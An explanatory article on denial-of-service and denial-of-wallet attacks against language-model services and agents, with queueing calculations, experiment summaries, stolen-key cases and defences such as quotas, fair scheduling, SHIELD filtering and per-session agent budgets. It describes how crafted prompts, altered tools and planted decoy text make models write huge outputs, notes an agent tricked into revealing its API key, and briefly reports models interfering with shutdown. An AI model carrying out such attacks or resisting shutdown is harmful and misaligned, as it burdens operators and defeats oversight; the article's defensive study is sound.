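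The heads are parallel units that look up earlier tokens. Each head stores a key and a value for every token, which is why there is a 2, and the width is how many numbers are in each. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128. At 2 bytes per number, it needs 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. A request with 1,000 tokens takes 0.33 GB, and one with 100,000 tokens takes about 33 GB, nearly a quarter of the 141 GB on an Nvidia H200 GPU. Some newer models store much less per token, but many also accept longer conversations.

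The server can free this memory when the answer ends, so a request with a long prompt and a short answer may hold it for seconds, while one with a long answer may hold it for minutes. If the caches outgrow the memory while the model is writing, the server has to pause some requests and later reload or recompute their caches, which adds work.

### One long request in a hundred

Queueing theory shows how much harm a few long requests can do. Take a server that handles one request at a time in order of arrival, with requests arriving at random at an average rate $\lambda$. Let $S$ be the time a request takes and $\rho = \lambda E[S]$ the share of the time that the server is busy. The average wait before the server starts on a request is

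$$W = \frac{\lambda E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}$$

The term $\lambda E[S^2]/2$ is the average time the server still needs to finish its current request when a new one arrives, counted as zero if the server is idle. Dividing by $1-\rho$ accounts for the requests already in the queue.

Suppose 0.4 requests arrive per second and each takes 1 second. The server is busy 40% of the time, and the average wait is 0.4 / (2 × 0.6) = 0.33 seconds. Now let 1% of the requests take 100 seconds. The server is busy 79.6% of the time, and $E[S^2]$ rises from 1 to 100.99:

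$$W = \frac{0.4 \times 100.99}{2 \times 0.204} \approx 99 \text{ seconds}$$

One long request every four minutes or so has made the average wait 300 times as long.

Most of this comes from the uneven lengths rather than the extra work. If every request took 1.99 seconds, the server would be just as busy, but the average wait would be just under 4 seconds. With the uneven mix, the server spends 40% of its time on the long requests. A request that arrives during one waits another 50 seconds on average for it to finish, and then waits for the requests already in the queue. If slightly more than 1.5% of the requests were long, the server couldn't keep up and the queue would grow without limit.

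With batching, a long answer takes up one place in the batch instead of the whole server, so short requests can overtake it. Short requests have to wait only when long answers fill all the places or all the memory. The average number of long answers in progress is their arrival rate times their duration. If one arrives every 250 seconds and lasts 100 seconds, the average is 0.4, which is harmless on a server with 100 places. To fill those places, the attacker would have to send about one per second.

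A fuller batch slows every step, so each answer takes longer and more of them overlap. A server that can handle a moderate attack may therefore fail suddenly under a slightly stronger one.

Having many servers helps for a similar reason. Suppose 100 of the simple servers share one queue and receive 100 times the traffic, of which 1% is still long. By a standard approximation, the average wait is then well under a second, because at least one server is nearly always free. The attacker would also have to send 100 times as many long requests to keep their share at 1%. None of this helps a service that is already close to its limit, where even a few per cent of extra work can make the queue grow.

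### Tests on private servers

Two of the attacks from earlier sections have been tested for their effect on servers. The larger effects were reported for ThinkTrap, which searches for prompts that produce very long answers. In the introduction to their paper, Li and colleagues report that five such prompts a minute slowed a server with 16 accelerators until responses took up to 100 times as long and throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal. Their detailed results come from two smaller servers, each receiving ten prompts a minute.

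One of these ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, a gaming GPU from 2018, and capped each answer at 32,768 tokens. Each prompt caused about four minutes of computation. Prompts arrived at ten a minute, so about 40 answers should have been in progress before the earliest ones finished. The response time did rise steadily until about the 40th prompt, then a little more slowly. At first, no card used more than 4 GB of memory. After 80 prompts, or eight minutes, the fullest card used 8 GB, which left too little room for new work, and many requests failed or timed out. The server partly recovered but later ran out of memory again.

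The other server ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Huawei Ascend chips with 64 GB each. It collapsed after several tens of prompts, even with a filter that cut off repetitive answers. The model takes about 140 GB, which leaves at most 370 GB for the caches. If the cap was again 32,768 tokens, a full-length answer takes 10.7 GB, so about 35 fit, which is similar to the number of prompts that caused the collapse.

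The small server was very weak, though, and slowed noticeably even when Li and colleagues limited every answer to 256 tokens. Ten answers of that length per minute is only 43 tokens per second, so a handful of ordinary users might have slowed it too. It also ran on Transformers, a software library meant more for experiments than for serving many people. The test shows that one account can disable a weak server while staying within a common request limit, but it provides little evidence about servers set up for heavy use.

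The other attack, *Beyond Max Tokens*, uses altered tools to make agents write tens of thousands of tokens. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a much more powerful machine with eight H200 GPUs. They ran 25 agent tasks at a time alongside a fixed ordinary workload that represented other users. The agents' caches typically peaked at less than 1% of the available space with unaltered tools, but the altered tools raised the peak to 35 to 74%, depending on the model and the tasks.

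These numbers also fit the memory calculation. On one set of tasks, Llama-3.3-70B wrote 77,000 tokens per task, so 25 tasks at full length would need about 630 GB of memory. The eight GPUs have about 1,100 GB, part of which holds the model, and measured use peaked at 66% of the cache space.

The ordinary workload lost about half its throughput on average. GLM-4.5-Air had the smallest loss, 35% (from 3,734 to 2,410 tokens per second), and Qwen-3-32B had the largest, 66% (from 5,093 to 1,738). OverThink-style decoy problems, which lengthen a single answer, mostly had little effect because answers ended before enough of them could pile up.

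The cache never filled up in this test, so the server probably didn't turn anyone away, and the other users just got slower answers. The test compared a busy server with one whose agents had almost nothing to do, so twenty-five honest users with equally long tasks would presumably have slowed the others just as much. The attack matters because whoever controls a tool can turn short tasks into long ones. Zhou and colleagues caution that production systems may behave differently. Agents that can run code also avoid most of the writing.

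### From one server to a large provider

Li and colleagues ran their stress tests only on private and university machines. They sent commercial services a limited number of queries to measure answer lengths, taking care not to disrupt anyone. Their experiments therefore show that crafted prompts can make a commercial model write long answers, but not that such prompts can slow the service down.

By a rough calculation, doubling the traffic to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would take more than 200 attacking accounts. Li and colleagues put the model's use at 88.8 billion tokens in one week of June 2025, or about 147,000 per second. An account that sends ten prompts a minute and gets 4,096 tokens for each adds about 680 per second, or half a per cent. One account's true share is probably much smaller, because the weekly figure seems to cover only the routing service through which the researchers reached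 the model. But if the figure includes input tokens, which need less computation, the calculation understates the attack's effect somewhat.

An attacker with hundreds of accounts is close to running an ordinary flood, in which many machines send requests at once. If the attacker's prompts make answers ten times longer, the same load takes roughly a tenth as many requests, so a limit on requests per account blocks less of the attack.

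A large provider also doesn't necessarily run all its machines as one pool. It may divide them by model, region or customer, and some customers rent dedicated capacity. Results from small servers may apply to these customers more closely than the provider's size suggests, because each one has, in effect, a small server inside a large data centre.

### Who pays for the tokens

An attacker who is billed by the token pays for the attack. At Gemini's 2025 price of $10 per million output tokens, the account in the calculation would cost about $25 an hour, or $590 a day. An attacker who wanted to double the traffic would pay about $127,000 a day. The provider would receive that money, so it would benefit financially, at least until it had to turn other customers away.

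So attackers have good reason to let someone else pay:

| How the attacker reaches the model | Who pays for the extra tokens |
|---|---|
| Own account, paying by the token | The attacker |
| Free tier | The company that offers it |
| Flat subscription | The provider, for everything beyond the fee |
| Public application built on a paid model | The application's owner |
| Stolen key | The key's owner, unless the provider waives the bill |
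| Text planted in a page, file or tool result | Whoever runs the agent that reads it |

Attackers can often use models for free. Li and colleagues note that outside hosts offered four of the eight models in their study free of charge to promote their platforms. But if a host keeps its free tier small, each account can do little damage.

Planting text costs an attacker almost nothing, but the attacker can't choose when or how often an agent reads it. Planted text is therefore better suited to raising bills than to causing an outage at a particular time.

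Wasting someone else's tokens also earns the attacker nothing directly. A competitor or an extortionist may still want to do it, but someone who gets hold of a working key can make money by selling access, which probably explains much of the abuse so far.

### Outages on record

When an AI service fails under load, the cause may be crafted inputs, a flood of ordinary requests from attackers, or more customers than the provider expected. All three produce slow answers and error messages, so outsiders depend largely on the provider to tell them the cause.

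ChatGPT had repeated outages in November 2023. OpenAI attributed them to an abnormal traffic pattern that looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic from many machines. It did not mention prompts that required unusually large amounts of computation.

The Chinese company DeepSeek's service was disrupted in January 2025, shortly after the release of its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek reported large-scale malicious attacks and temporarily restricted new registrations. In their survey of resource threats, Zhang and colleagues instead blame heavy traffic combined with the computation needed for R1's long reasoning, which they say had been underestimated. Their source is a post on the website of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, so DeepSeek's own account deserves at least as much weight. Both explanations could be true, and an attack would have needed little traffic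 to disrupt a service that was already near capacity. If demand was the main cause, honest users whose requests produced long answers unintentionally overloaded the service in the way a sponge attack tries to.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages at about the same time. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Anthropic traced its errors to an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI reported a routing error, which it fixed after about half an hour. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre, and some of its services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. It said the Memphis outage had also affected companies that use its computing power, but nobody has confirmed a common cause for the three outages. None of the companies' explanations involves an attack.

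None of these companies attributed its outage to crafted inputs. This is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare, because public explanations are short and a slow stream of prompts that need heavy computation could look like high demand, especially if the answers are correct. But providers count tokens for every account, so an attack large enough to stop a major service would be hard to miss.

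### Stolen keys and the largest bills

The largest documented losses come from theft. An API key is a secret string that identifies a program to a provider as a paying customer, so anyone who has it can spend the customer's money. The security firm Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for using cloud-hosted models through stolen credentials or exposed access points.

In November 2026, Google published *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Cloud, 2026), a report on such cases by its threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business. According to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), the report describes fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and as much as $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. One intruder made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 per second,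 according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). In several cases the intruders switched on AI services that the victim had never enabled, so even a company that doesn't use language models can get a large bill for them.

The thieves mostly want to use the tokens themselves or resell them. According to Sugue, one reseller offered unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month while a victim company paid almost $1 million for the usage. Covering that bill would take about 16,000 monthly subscriptions, so the business only works if someone else pays for the usage.

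METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, has described a theft of its own model credits. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a cloud machine with a web page that was supposed to require a login. AI had written most of the page, and a flaw silently disabled the login. An attacker found the page, asked an agent to reveal its key, and used the key for three weeks. The stolen credits were worth about $600,000, although the models' developer had given them to METR for free.

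METR says it took so long to notice because its staff were used to experiments with enormous token counts and to spurious error messages. METR also wasn't paying, so it had no natural ceiling on spending and no growing bill to alert anyone. It had no way to set a limit on keys of this kind.

Small teams have less money in reserve to cover an unexpected bill. Three developers in Mexico, who usually spent $180 a month, got a bill of about $82,000 for two days in February 2026 after someone stole their API key, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. The story rests on a Reddit post by one of the developers, who wrote that Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

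Criminals also search for exposed systems in bulk. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that Pillar Security's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. These figures count attempts and don't show how often attacks on real systems succeed.

None of these cases needed an input that makes the model do an unusual amount of computation. Thieves who resell access send ordinary prompts in huge numbers, so a filter for strange prompts or looping answers would probably miss them. In the experiments on agents whose history is billed repeatedly, the most expensive session cost $3.40, so it would take almost 300,000 such sessions to reach $1 million.

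### A bill from a search engine

An application's owner can also lose money without an attack or theft. Yue (2026), in *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results*, describes an imitation of a news site on which a Gemini model generates every page, including the links, when someone opens it. After receiving a $600 bill, Yue first suspected a stolen key, but almost all the traffic came from one address belonging to Google's web crawler, the program that collects pages for its search engine. Every visit produced new text and new links, so the crawler never ran out of pages, and Yue paid Google for the tokens each time.

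A malicious visitor could have run up the same bill by opening pages on a schedule. Any public page that calls a paid model on every visit lets strangers spend its owner's money, even if they know nothing about how the model works.

### How serious the threat is, and for whom

Crafted inputs alone seem unlikely to cause an outage at a large provider, because one attacker can add only a tiny fraction to the load and has to pay for it unless the access is free or stolen. They are more likely to cost the provider money. On free tiers and flat subscriptions, longer answers bring in no extra revenue and use capacity that the provider could have sold.

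Planted text could change this, because it could make many honest users' accounts do extra work at the same time, which a limit on each account wouldn't prevent. In the earlier tests on OpenAI's o1, a decoy problem added about 7,000 reasoning tokens to each request. If agents read a page with such a decoy a million times a day, they would add about 81,000 tokens per second, more than half of the Gemini traffic in the calculation above. No one has shown this in practice. The attacker would need to get text into something extremely popular, such as a widely used software package, and the decoy would have to keep triggering the extra reasoning.

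Outages are a much more serious threat to small deployments, such as a university or company that runs an open model on four or eight accelerators. In both detailed ThinkTrap tests, the server failed, and the attacker needed only one account and a few minutes. The risk to such a server depends mostly on who can reach it. If it accepts requests only from staff, an outsider must first steal a login or plant text that a staff member's agent will read. The damage is temporary, because the operator can restart the server and block the account.

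Owners of applications built on someone else's model are unlikely to cause or suffer an outage this way, but they are the most exposed to bills. The documented losses are up to $1 million from stolen credentials, about $2,150 from an accidental loop and $600 from a crawler. In experiments, crafted inputs have cost a few dollars per session. These figures aren't entirely comparable, because people report large losses more often than small ones and the researchers capped their own spending. Still, an owner with limited time should probably secure the keys before looking for sponge prompts. METR's stolen key had no spending limit, which would have capped the loss regardless of what the thief sent.

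## Protecting a service with caps, quotas and detection

"Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks", the 2020 paper that introduced the attack, also proposes a simple defence. Before deploying a model, the operator measures the time or energy that each of a set of ordinary inputs takes and sets a cut-off. Any later run that reaches the cut-off ends with an error message, which limits how much an attacker can waste per request.

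A cut-off works well when ordinary inputs all use about the same amount of energy. On the pronoun task in the sponge experiments, a cut-off at 12 joules would have limited the attack to twice the normal energy instead of 26.6 times. Requests to a current language model vary far more. In the earlier measurements of Qwen 3 32B, answers to reasoning problems were about 11 times as long as casual replies, so a cut-off that lets an average reasoning problem finish also lets an attacker make a casual reply about 11 times as long.

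An error message also doesn't help a machine that needs an answer immediately. For self-driving cars, the same researchers recommended designing for the worst case and providing a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in the lane while alerting the human driver.

Operators of language models therefore combine several limits, starting with what a user may send.

### Limiting and screening the input

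An input limit caps the computation needed to read the prompt and the memory the prompt takes up. It has to count tokens rather than characters. But it does little against attacks that lengthen the answer, such as ThinkTrap and Chatter Attack, which need only about 20 tokens of input. The limit mostly stops people with a long contract or a large codebase, whose requests may need only a short answer.

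Operators can also examine what the prompt contains. A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model and rejects gibberish, but it misses attacks written in fluent language. Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, describe a more elaborate system that checks each prompt in three stages:

1. It turns the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares this with the lists for known attacks.
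2. It searches the prompt for exact pieces of known attacks, which an attacker may have hidden in a long harmless text.
3. It asks a separate language model whether the prompt is likely to cause excessive computation.

SHIELD blocks any prompt that fails a stage. If an attack passes all three and causes an abnormally long answer, another agent tests parts of the prompt on an isolated copy of the target model until it finds the part responsible, then adds that part to the database. If the attack is a new type, the system also rewrites the instructions for the third stage. SHIELD can thus adapt to an attack without retraining any model, but only after the attack has succeeded once.

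The table gives F1 scores out of 100, with Llama 2 as the target. A filter gets a high F1 score only if it catches most attacks and most of what it rejects is an attack. The harm filter uses a language model to judge each prompt, without SHIELD's database of examples.

| Attack | Its prompts | Perplexity filter | Harm filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | Fluent requests with many subtasks | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
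| GCG-DoS | Meaningless text | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | Partly meaningful text | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | Meaningless text | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

SHIELD's advantage over the perplexity filter comes almost entirely from AutoDoS. On the other three attacks, the much simpler filter did about as well.

The false alarms are harder to judge. Sivaroopan and colleagues set the first stage's threshold so that it rejected no harmless prompt in a validation set of 100 prompts. The F1 scores combine false alarms with missed attacks. The harmless prompts came from standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, programming and science, so we don't know how SHIELD would treat a legitimate customer who asks for a long report in many parts, which is roughly what an AutoDoS prompt looks like. The tests also used existing attacks, two of which the same researchers helped develop, and no attacker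 tried to adapt to SHIELD.

The first two stages take 97 and 63 milliseconds, and the third takes 1,600. Sivaroopan and colleagues point out that catching an attack early saves most of this time. But a harmless prompt has to pass all three stages, so honest users wait about 1.8 seconds longer before the target model starts.

Sivaroopan and colleagues concede that an attacker can also overload the defending model. They run it separately from the target and suggest tightly capping its output, since it only has to give a verdict. If it reaches the cap, the system can treat the prompt as suspicious. The cap limits the damage from each prompt, but an attacker could still send many prompts that need checking. *From Shield to Target*, a 2026 paper cited by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, describes attacks on such guard models through documents, tool results and shared memory.

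### Counting tokens instead of requests

Many services limit how many requests an account may send per minute. If the limit is ten, a customer whose replies average 300 tokens can use 3,000 tokens a minute, while an attacker whose prompts produce replies of 30,000 tokens can use 300,000, or 5,000 a second. In the fastest case, the eight H200 GPUs in the *Beyond Max Tokens* experiment delivered about that many tokens per second to all their ordinary users before the attack. In a day, the attacker's account would use 432 million tokens, worth $4,320 at $10 per million.

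A limit on simultaneous requests helps more. If the model generates 50 tokens a second for each request, a 30,000-token reply takes ten minutes, so the attacker soon has 100 replies in progress. Allowing only two at a time would reduce the account's use to 100 tokens a second.

A quota can also count tokens, but the provider doesn't know the length of a reply in advance. The provider can deduct the tokens afterwards, but then replies already in progress may exceed the quota. Or it can reserve enough tokens for the longest possible reply and return the unused ones. With a quota of 60,000 tokens a minute and a cap of 30,000 per reply, reserving tokens admits at most two requests at once, even if each reply has only 300 tokens. A customer who wants to sort 1,000 emails quickly would have to request a lower cap for each reply.

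Token quotas apply to accounts, so an attacker can get around them by opening more accounts. Text planted in a web page or tool result uses up the quotas of the users whose agents read it. A thief with a stolen key uses its owner's quota, so the owner also needs a cap on total spending.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, recommended user quotas and limits on the number of requests. Its other advice included:

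- limits on input size, on queued actions and on total actions;
- timeouts for expensive operations;
- monitoring for unusual consumption;
- systems that keep part of the service running under heavy load;
- less access to token probabilities.

The last of these would hinder the black-box version of Chatter Attack, but not ThinkTrap, which needs only a token count.

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, and OWASP no longer considers limits on the number of requests sufficient. It calls for cost controls that take tokens into account, spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop an agent when it crosses a limit. The ranking mostly reflects opinion, since a vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of it and incident data for the rest.

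The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy is less useful for setting limits on a language model, because its index lists energy-latency attacks only under predictive AI.

### Capping answers that may need to be long

An output cap limits the tokens and memory that one reply can use. In the example with ten requests a minute, lowering the cap from 30,000 tokens to 4,096 would reduce the attacker's use from 300,000 tokens a minute to about 41,000. The cap doesn't limit the total an agent can use across many replies.

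A cap is easy to choose when the task is narrow. A translation service can limit output to a few times the length of the input and will rarely cut off an honest user. The choice is harder for a general assistant because normal token use varies widely between tasks. In Chatter Attack's tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ordinary work in a computer terminal used about twice as many tokens as school mathematics problems under attack. A single cap low enough to stop the attack on the mathematics problems would have cut off the average terminal task.

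A cap that cuts off a reasoning model can also waste the tokens it has already generated. The final answer comes after the reasoning, so the user may pay for thousands of tokens and receive no answer. If the user tries again, the cap has increased the total cost.

Zhang and colleagues describe more selective methods in their survey of resource threats. Developers can train a model to keep its reasoning within a budget, stop it from reflecting further once it is certain enough, or give difficult questions a larger budget than easy ones. However, most of these methods are meant to save money on honest requests, and an attacker may be able to exploit them. A decoy problem can make an easy question look difficult, so that it gets a larger budget. Stopping when the model is certain may not work against Chatter Attack, which is designed to keep the model uncertain.

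If the provider asks users to pay for long reasoning or set their own budgets, it doesn't have to guess which questions deserve 30,000 tokens. But a user whose agent reads a decoy would still pay for unwanted reasoning.

### Sharing the server fairly

A server that takes requests in order of arrival can give most of its time to whoever sends the most work. A server that uses fair scheduling tracks how many tokens it has recently produced for each user and next serves those who have had the fewest. If ten users are waiting and one is an attacker, the attacker gets about a tenth of the capacity, however long their requests are.

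Fair scheduling disrupts honest users less than a cap, because a long job takes longer at busy times but still finishes. It doesn't limit total resource use, because an attacker can use the whole machine when nobody else is waiting. It also fails if the attacker has many accounts. With 90 attacking accounts and 10 honest users, the honest users together get a tenth of the capacity. Pausing and resuming answers also adds work for the server.

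According to Sivaroopan and colleagues, a defence called PD3F moves suspected attackers back in the queue and gradually reduces the number of tokens they may use. They object that an attacker can switch accounts, and that catching one attacker doesn't stop others from using the same prompt. An honest user mistaken for an attacker would get slower and eventually shorter replies.

OWASP's 2025 entry also recommends adding capacity automatically as demand grows. This keeps a service on rented machines running under attack, but the operator pays for the extra machines, so automatic scaling needs its own limit.

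### Stopping an answer while the model writes it

Detection during generation can stop a runaway answer long before it reaches the cap. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe RecurrentDetector, which looks for repeating patterns in a model's activations and stops the model when it finds a loop. Part of PD3F also works during generation, by making the end-of-sequence token more likely.

Such methods limit how long a loop can last. They are much less useful against answers that keep changing, such as some that Chatter Attack produces. A filter for repetitive answers also didn't protect a server from ThinkTrap. A strict detector may cut short legitimate output that is repetitive, such as a long table or a file of test data.

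The survey found few defences made specifically for reasoning that doesn't end, and hardly any that explicitly address overthinking in agents. Two systems published since, in September and November 2026, focus on agents and rely mostly on the host's own counts.

### Four limits on an agent's session

In their study of denial of wallet, Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested four safeguards in the host, which applies them after a tool has returned its result and before the next call to the model. They tried three settings:

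| What the host limits | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt size: input tokens per session / per call | 20,000 / 8,000 | 50,000 / 20,000 | 200,000 / 100,000 |
| Context growth: extra tokens from one call to the next | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Repeated calls: consecutive turns with tools / total tool calls | 3 / 10 | 5 / 15 | 10 / 30 |
| Total spend per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

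The growth limit has a second condition for sessions that begin with a short prompt. With $p_t$ as the number of input tokens in call $t$, the moderate setting stops a session if

$$p_t - p_{t-1} > 10{,}000 \quad\text{or}\quad \left(\frac{p_t-p_{t-1}}{p_1} > 3 \ \text{ and } \ p_t-p_{t-1} > 2{,}000\right)$$

For example, a session that starts with 1,000 tokens can grow by at most 3,000 in one step, and one that starts with 5,000 can grow by at most 10,000.

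Zhang, Xia and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks, and the safeguards stopped all of them under each of the three settings. The growth limit contributed the most. Without it, five of the six types of attack ran for two to four more calls before the host stopped them, and used 4 to 15 times as many resources. In live sessions, the safeguards stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and the provider's own limit on request size stopped the other two.

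Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also constructed six sessions that exploited knowledge of the moderate thresholds, plus an obvious attack for comparison. One session grew by 9,999 tokens at each step, one token below the growth limit, and hit the prompt-size limit at the third call. The most expensive constructed session cost $0.105 before the safeguards stopped it. The researchers designed these simulations to show each limit at work, so they are weaker evidence than a determined attacker's attempt to get past all four limits would be.

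An attacker who stays just below the limits can still cost the operator almost $0.10 per session, about seven times the average for a harmless one. For the company with 10,000 sessions a day, that would be up to $1,000 instead of $140. This is much less than the $8,200 without limits, but the operator would still notice the extra cost.

The host checked all four safeguards in about 4 millionths of a second, so they added almost no delay. False alarms depended on the limit and the tasks tested. The moderate growth limit interrupted 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, both with very short first prompts. At that rate, a service with a million harmless sessions a day would interrupt about 1,900 of them. A simple ceiling of 20,000 tokens interrupted none of the 1,050 runs. It also stopped the attacks, but only after they had used about a quarter of the resources they would have used without it. With a slightly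 adjusted growth limit, they used 5%.

The moderate limit on repeated calls interrupted all 60 of the longer harmless tasks, which needed 8 to 12 steps. When the host applied this limit only to sessions whose history was also growing suspiciously, it interrupted none of the 60 tasks, and the four safeguards together still stopped all 41 attacks. The spending limit still interrupted seven of the 60 tasks.

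In a separate test with 24 long tasks, a fixed limit of $0.10 let 13 finish and interrupted nine after the agent had completed nine of ten steps, so the operator paid for nearly all the work on those nine tasks and got no result. When a host raised the limit to $0.13 and then $0.16 as it verified progress, 22 tasks finished. Zhang, Xia and colleagues caution that the larger budget itself may explain the improvement.

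### Shortening the history, and who applies the limits

A host can reduce the need for these limits by shortening the history before sending it back. Deleting old results is the simplest way, but it breaks tasks that depend on them. In the same study, when the host replaced each old result with a short list of facts, agents solved 10 of 12 such tasks with one provider and 11 of 12 with another, compared with 2 of 12 after deletion. The host made the lists using fixed rules, without another model call, and this removed an attacker's padding while keeping the facts. The method presumably works best when a tool returns records with known fields, because fixed rules would be less reliable at picking out the important sentences in free text.

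Few tool developers seem to include such limits. Zhang, Xia and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for tool servers and related software that use the Model Context Protocol. Only 17 had any of the four types of safeguard, only one limited cost, and none had all four. However, the audit covered tool software, and the researchers argue that the limits belong in the host. They reported the problem to the maintainers of the protocol's Python software, who replied that the host application is responsible for what goes back to the model. The audit shows that a host shouldn't rely on tools to enforce limits. It doesn't show how many hosts lack protection, and it couldn't detect limits that an operator sets outside the code.

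### A separate budget for every subtask

The other system is Bounded Autonomy, which Chen and colleagues published in November 2026. The host divides a task into a fixed set of subtasks and gives each one a budget only once, so an agent can't get more by starting again or changing its plan. The host releases the budget for the next subtask only after it confirms that the current one is finished, and it checks this in the business's own records rather than relying on the agent's report.

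Chen and colleagues base the budgets on harmless runs. For each task, they find the subtask that needed the most tokens, and they set the budget near the upper end of these values, with a small margin. Before every call to the model, a gateway in the host reserves

$$q = I + O_{\max}$$

where $I$ is the number of input tokens and $O_{\max}$ is the output cap. If a call has 5,000 input tokens and a cap of 16,000, the gateway reserves 21,000. If the model writes only 2,000, the remaining 14,000 go back into the budget. The spending limit in the previous system acts only after a session has crossed it, whereas this one refuses a call that might exceed the budget. The total therefore can't pass the overall cap as long as the provider counts tokens correctly and enforces the output cap.

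The gateway also stops agents that repeat the same call or error without making progress. The host can then try to resume the interrupted subtask, up to three times per task, using tokens from a reserve of 10% of the overall budget.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, mostly simulated customer service, and compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but none of the protections. On harmless tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents succeeded 76% of the time, and the protected one used 0.2% more tokens overall. The difference ranged from 44% fewer tokens to 9% more, depending on the type of task. The table shows results for the strongest version of each attack on the same model.

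| Attack | Tokens per task, unprotected → protected | Success, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|
| Padding added up to four times | 274,700 → 212,800 | 57% → 43% |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 → about 211,000 | 3 percentage points lower |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 → 207,200 | 43% → 48% |

The large saving is against oversized tool results. A plain limit on their size might have achieved much of it, but Chen and colleagues compared their system only with the unprotected agent. The system saved just 5% against false timeouts, partly because that attack didn't waste many tokens. Results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were similar, with a saving of about 74% against oversized tool results.

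The paper doesn't report how often the system recognised an attack or wrongly interrupted harmless work. The equal success rates on harmless tasks suggest that wrong interruptions were either rare or easy to recover from. The tasks suited the design because the host knew the subtasks in advance and could check each one in a database. Research or open-ended programming would be much harder to divide this way.

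The budgets on their own stopped a lot of useful work. Under the three attacks, the protected agent completed 55 to 64% of tasks with the reserve for resuming subtasks, but only 21 to 31% without it. An attacker who can't run up the bill may therefore still be able to prevent the agent from finishing. Chen and colleagues tested only attacks fixed in advance, so we don't know how the system would do against someone who deliberately causes interruptions until the three attempts are used up.

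## Stopping one's own agent by limiting its resources

Operators usually limit an agent's tokens or spending to avoid a large bill. The same limits might stop an agent that has begun to do harm, for example by deleting the wrong files or breaking into a network. They work only if the person who wants to stop the agent controls something it needs, such as the host, a password, the model, the computer or the electricity.

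In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of emergency stops, Perez (2026) points out that the program that carries out a model's requests is ordinary software, so people can stop it by ordinary means, no matter what the model writes. This matters because, in experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

### What a budget can prevent

Suppose that a harmful result takes $k$ actions and each action costs $c$. A budget $B$ prevents it only if

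$$B < k \times c$$

If the harm takes 200 actions at 5 cents each, it costs 10 dollars, and a budget of 5 dollars stops the agent halfway. But the budget also has to cover the agent's real work. If its longest legitimate task costs 20 dollars, no budget can allow that task and still prevent the harm. Some harm costs almost nothing, such as deleting a database, which may take a single command. Any budget that lets the agent work at all would cover that command.

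Budgets are more useful against harm that builds up gradually. If an agent spends 5 cents on each wrong invoice it sends, a 5-dollar budget doesn't prevent the harm, but it limits the agent to 100 invoices.

A recent test shows what a serious attack can cost. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK government's AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026), no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the newer model a head start. The table shows the costs and times from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

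| Run | Model usage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest of 12 runs | $50 | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, median of 11 completed runs | $429 | 42.6 hours |

A budget of $168 would have stopped only about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. Stopping the fastest run would have required a budget under $50.

All three rows work out to roughly $10 an hour. At that rate, a company that gives an agent a two-day programming job has to allow about $480, which would also pay for the median attack by either model. The limit can be much lower for short jobs. For example, a customer-service agent whose sessions normally cost a few cents can work under a limit of $0.50, less than 1/300 of the median cost of the attack.

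Budgets also become less effective as models improve. A $300 limit would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs, but at least half of its successor's runs would have finished within it. Smaller skilled tasks are already very cheap. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model solved a difficult problem in analysing compiled software in about ten minutes for $1.73.

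The number of tokens an attack needs also varies from run to run. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute tested models on an easier network, where a full attack took 32 steps. With up to 100 million tokens per run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. An operator can therefore estimate how likely a token limit is to prevent an attack, but can't identify a single safe limit.

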